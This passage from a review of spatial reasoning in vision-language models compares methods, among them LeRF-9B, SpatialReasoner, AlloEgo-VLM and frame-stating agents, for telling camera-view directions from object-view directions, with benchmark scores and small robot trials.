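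A further test rotated the drawn axes by 90 degrees. If the model had relied on the arrows alone, nearly all its answers about left and right should have been wrong. But its overall accuracy fell only from 58.0% to 54.1%, and its accuracy on imagined viewpoints fell by 8 points. The model was prompted to rely on the arrows over its own impression of the object, but evidently it often didn't, or it could answer some questions without them.

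The arrows can't have caused much of the loss on camera-view questions either, because LeRF-9B drew axes for only 3% of those questions, compared with more than 84% of the others. Its camera-view score was still about 6 points lower than the original model's, while the version trained only on questions showed no drop. Learning to predict axes therefore seems to have caused the loss.

### Writing out positions and directions

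In *SpatialReasoner*, Ma, Chou and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to write out the geometry. To work out which side of a bus faces a green board, the model estimates the 3D locations of both, subtracts one from the other to get the direction between them, and calculates the angles between that direction and the bus's front and left. Its coordinates assume level ground, which makes heights and directions easier to compare.

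Ma, Chou and colleagues generated the training data with programs that estimated objects' locations and directions in photographs. They left 24,000 examples unchecked and had people verify another 1,200. They trained the model first on worked solutions and then with reinforcement learning.

The model's overall score on 3DSRBench rose from 48.4% to 60.3%, and its orientation score rose from 40.6% to 55.2%. To test whether the coordinates mattered, Ma, Chou and colleagues trained another version on the same data without them. Before reinforcement learning, the version with coordinates scored 58.3% and the version without them scored 51.9%. Writing out the geometry therefore accounts for more of the gain than the extra data does, although it also gives the model more reasoning steps.

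The written steps let researchers test perception and calculation separately. On 300 questions with human-checked answers, the model estimated an object's direction to within 30 degrees only 35.5% of the time. When given the locations and directions, it calculated angles to that accuracy 55.0% of the time. Ma, Chou and colleagues conclude that most errors come from perception, but the second result shows that the model also has trouble calculating. Poor calculation may be mainly a weakness of small models, since the three leading models in the CueClash study were almost perfect when given coordinates.

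A model's answers can improve even when its estimates of direction don't. Reinforcement learning raised the 3DSRBench score from 58.3% to 60.3%, while the accuracy of the estimated directions fell from 35.5% to 31.0%. In the bus example, the models before and after this training disagreed by about 39 degrees on which way the bus faced, but both concluded that its right side faced the board. Many questions can be answered correctly despite errors of that size.

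The model's skills in estimating positions and directions also transferred poorly to a new kind of question that required combining them. When Ma, Chou and colleagues removed all questions about relations between several objects from the training data, the version that learned only from worked solutions scored 40.0% on such questions, about the same as the original model's 40.5%. A version trained only by reinforcement learning reached 46.6%. In Xiao and colleagues' tests on OmniSpatial, SpatialReasoner scored 35.1% on object-view questions and 40.4% on camera-view ones.

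### Making the reference frame explicit

If models mainly default to the camera's view, they may need help choosing a reference frame before they need better geometry. In *Geometrically-Constrained Agent for Spatial Reasoning*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) make a VLM state the reference frame before it uses any tools. They argue that a model told to imagine sitting on a sofa may otherwise plan its calculation from the camera's viewpoint, in which case even perfect tools would give the wrong answer.

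The reference frame can come from an object, a camera or the line between two places. If someone is washing their hands at a sink, the model has to infer that the person faces the sink, so their front points the opposite way from the sink's. Chen, Lu and colleagues report an average gain of about 37% over the unaided VLMs. This gain includes the effect of tools for 3D reconstruction and calculation, so we can't tell from it how much stating the frame contributed.

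AlloEgo-VLM, by Chen, Wei and colleagues, addresses questions that don't specify a frame of reference, such as "Where is the plant?" It gives the relation from both the camera's view and the object's view. Each training answer also describes the scene, the objects' positions in the picture and the directions they face.

Chen, Wei and colleagues built a dataset, AlloEgo-View, with about 4,000 training examples and 1,000 test examples. They corrected the first 500 training examples by hand, trained a model on them, had it draft more, and checked the drafts before adding them. They repeated this five times. The table gives scores from 1 to 10 for how closely the answers matched the correct ones.

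| Model | Way reference object faces | Camera-view relation | Object-view relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, told the answer format | 4.08 | 4.51 | 2.65 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, detailed instructions | 5.22 | 5.39 | 4.16 |
| AlloEgo-VLM, based on Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7.94 | 8.19 | 6.25 |
| GPT-4o, detailed instructions | 7.25 | 7.34 | 5.91 |

Detailed instructions about the two frames helped, and training helped more. But the object-view score was still the lowest, so distinguishing the frames didn't remove the difficulty of working out the object's frame. GPT-4o assigned the scores by comparing texts, so they aren't percentages of correct answers and may favour a model that has learned the expected style.

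In a more practical test, Chen, Wei and colleagues gave a simulated robot instructions such as "find the plant right of the sofa" and counted the object's own right as the correct side. When the sofa faced the robot, unmodified Qwen2.5-VL succeeded in none of 10 trials and AlloEgo-VLM in all 10. When a chair faced the robot, Qwen2.5-VL succeeded in 2 trials and AlloEgo-VLM in 10.

With a wheelchair facing away, however, success fell from 10 trials to 5. The unmodified model could succeed in this case by answering from the robot's own view. AlloEgo-VLM had to read the wheelchair's direction, and Chen, Wei and colleagues think that some distances and angles hid the necessary cues. For a person facing the robot, success rose only from 2 trials to 4. Correcting a model's habit of answering from the camera's view can therefore expose errors in reading the facing direction that the habit had hidden.

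### Losses on camera-view questions and the remaining gap

Other spatial training shows a similar trade-off. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, SenseNova-SI-1.1-7B, a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B with extra spatial training, scored 11 points higher than the original on object-view tasks but 3 points lower on camera-view ones. RoboBrain2.0-32B lost 1 point on object-view tasks and gained 5 on camera-view ones.

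SenseNova's gain was also uneven. Its accuracy at judging which way a person faces rose from 36.0% to 62.4%, but its accuracy on an object's own left and right stayed at about 35%. The tasks use different pictures, so the comparison isn't clean, but it suggests that a model can learn to report facing directions without learning to use them to tell an object's left from its right.

Repairs don't have to lower scores on camera-view questions. The Allocentric Perceiver improved scores on both camera-view and object-view questions, as did one of the trained models, Spatial-SSRL-7B, though by only 1 to 2 points. A system can also use the original VLM for questions that don't need the repair. SpatialReasoner does the full calculation even for easy questions, and its score on CV-Bench's distance questions fell from 83.2% to 73.3%. Ma, Chou and colleagues attribute that drop to questions that can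 be answered using shortcuts in the 2D image.

A repaired step can be important even if the gain is small. In the earlier example of four independent steps, each right 90% of the time, perfecting one step raises the score only from 66% to 73%. The repairs also rely on depth and direction estimates that contain errors. The gains from better axes, explicit coordinates and a clearly stated frame are consistent with several steps being weak.

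None of these repairs brings models close to people on varied photographs. LeRF-9B scored 54.0% on OmniSpatial's object-view questions, 40 points below the human score and slightly below the 55.9% GPT-5.6-Terra scored without any repair. APC came closest to closing the gap in COMFORT++, where the scenes contain only a few clearly visible objects, but it still got about one in ten left-or-right questions wrong.
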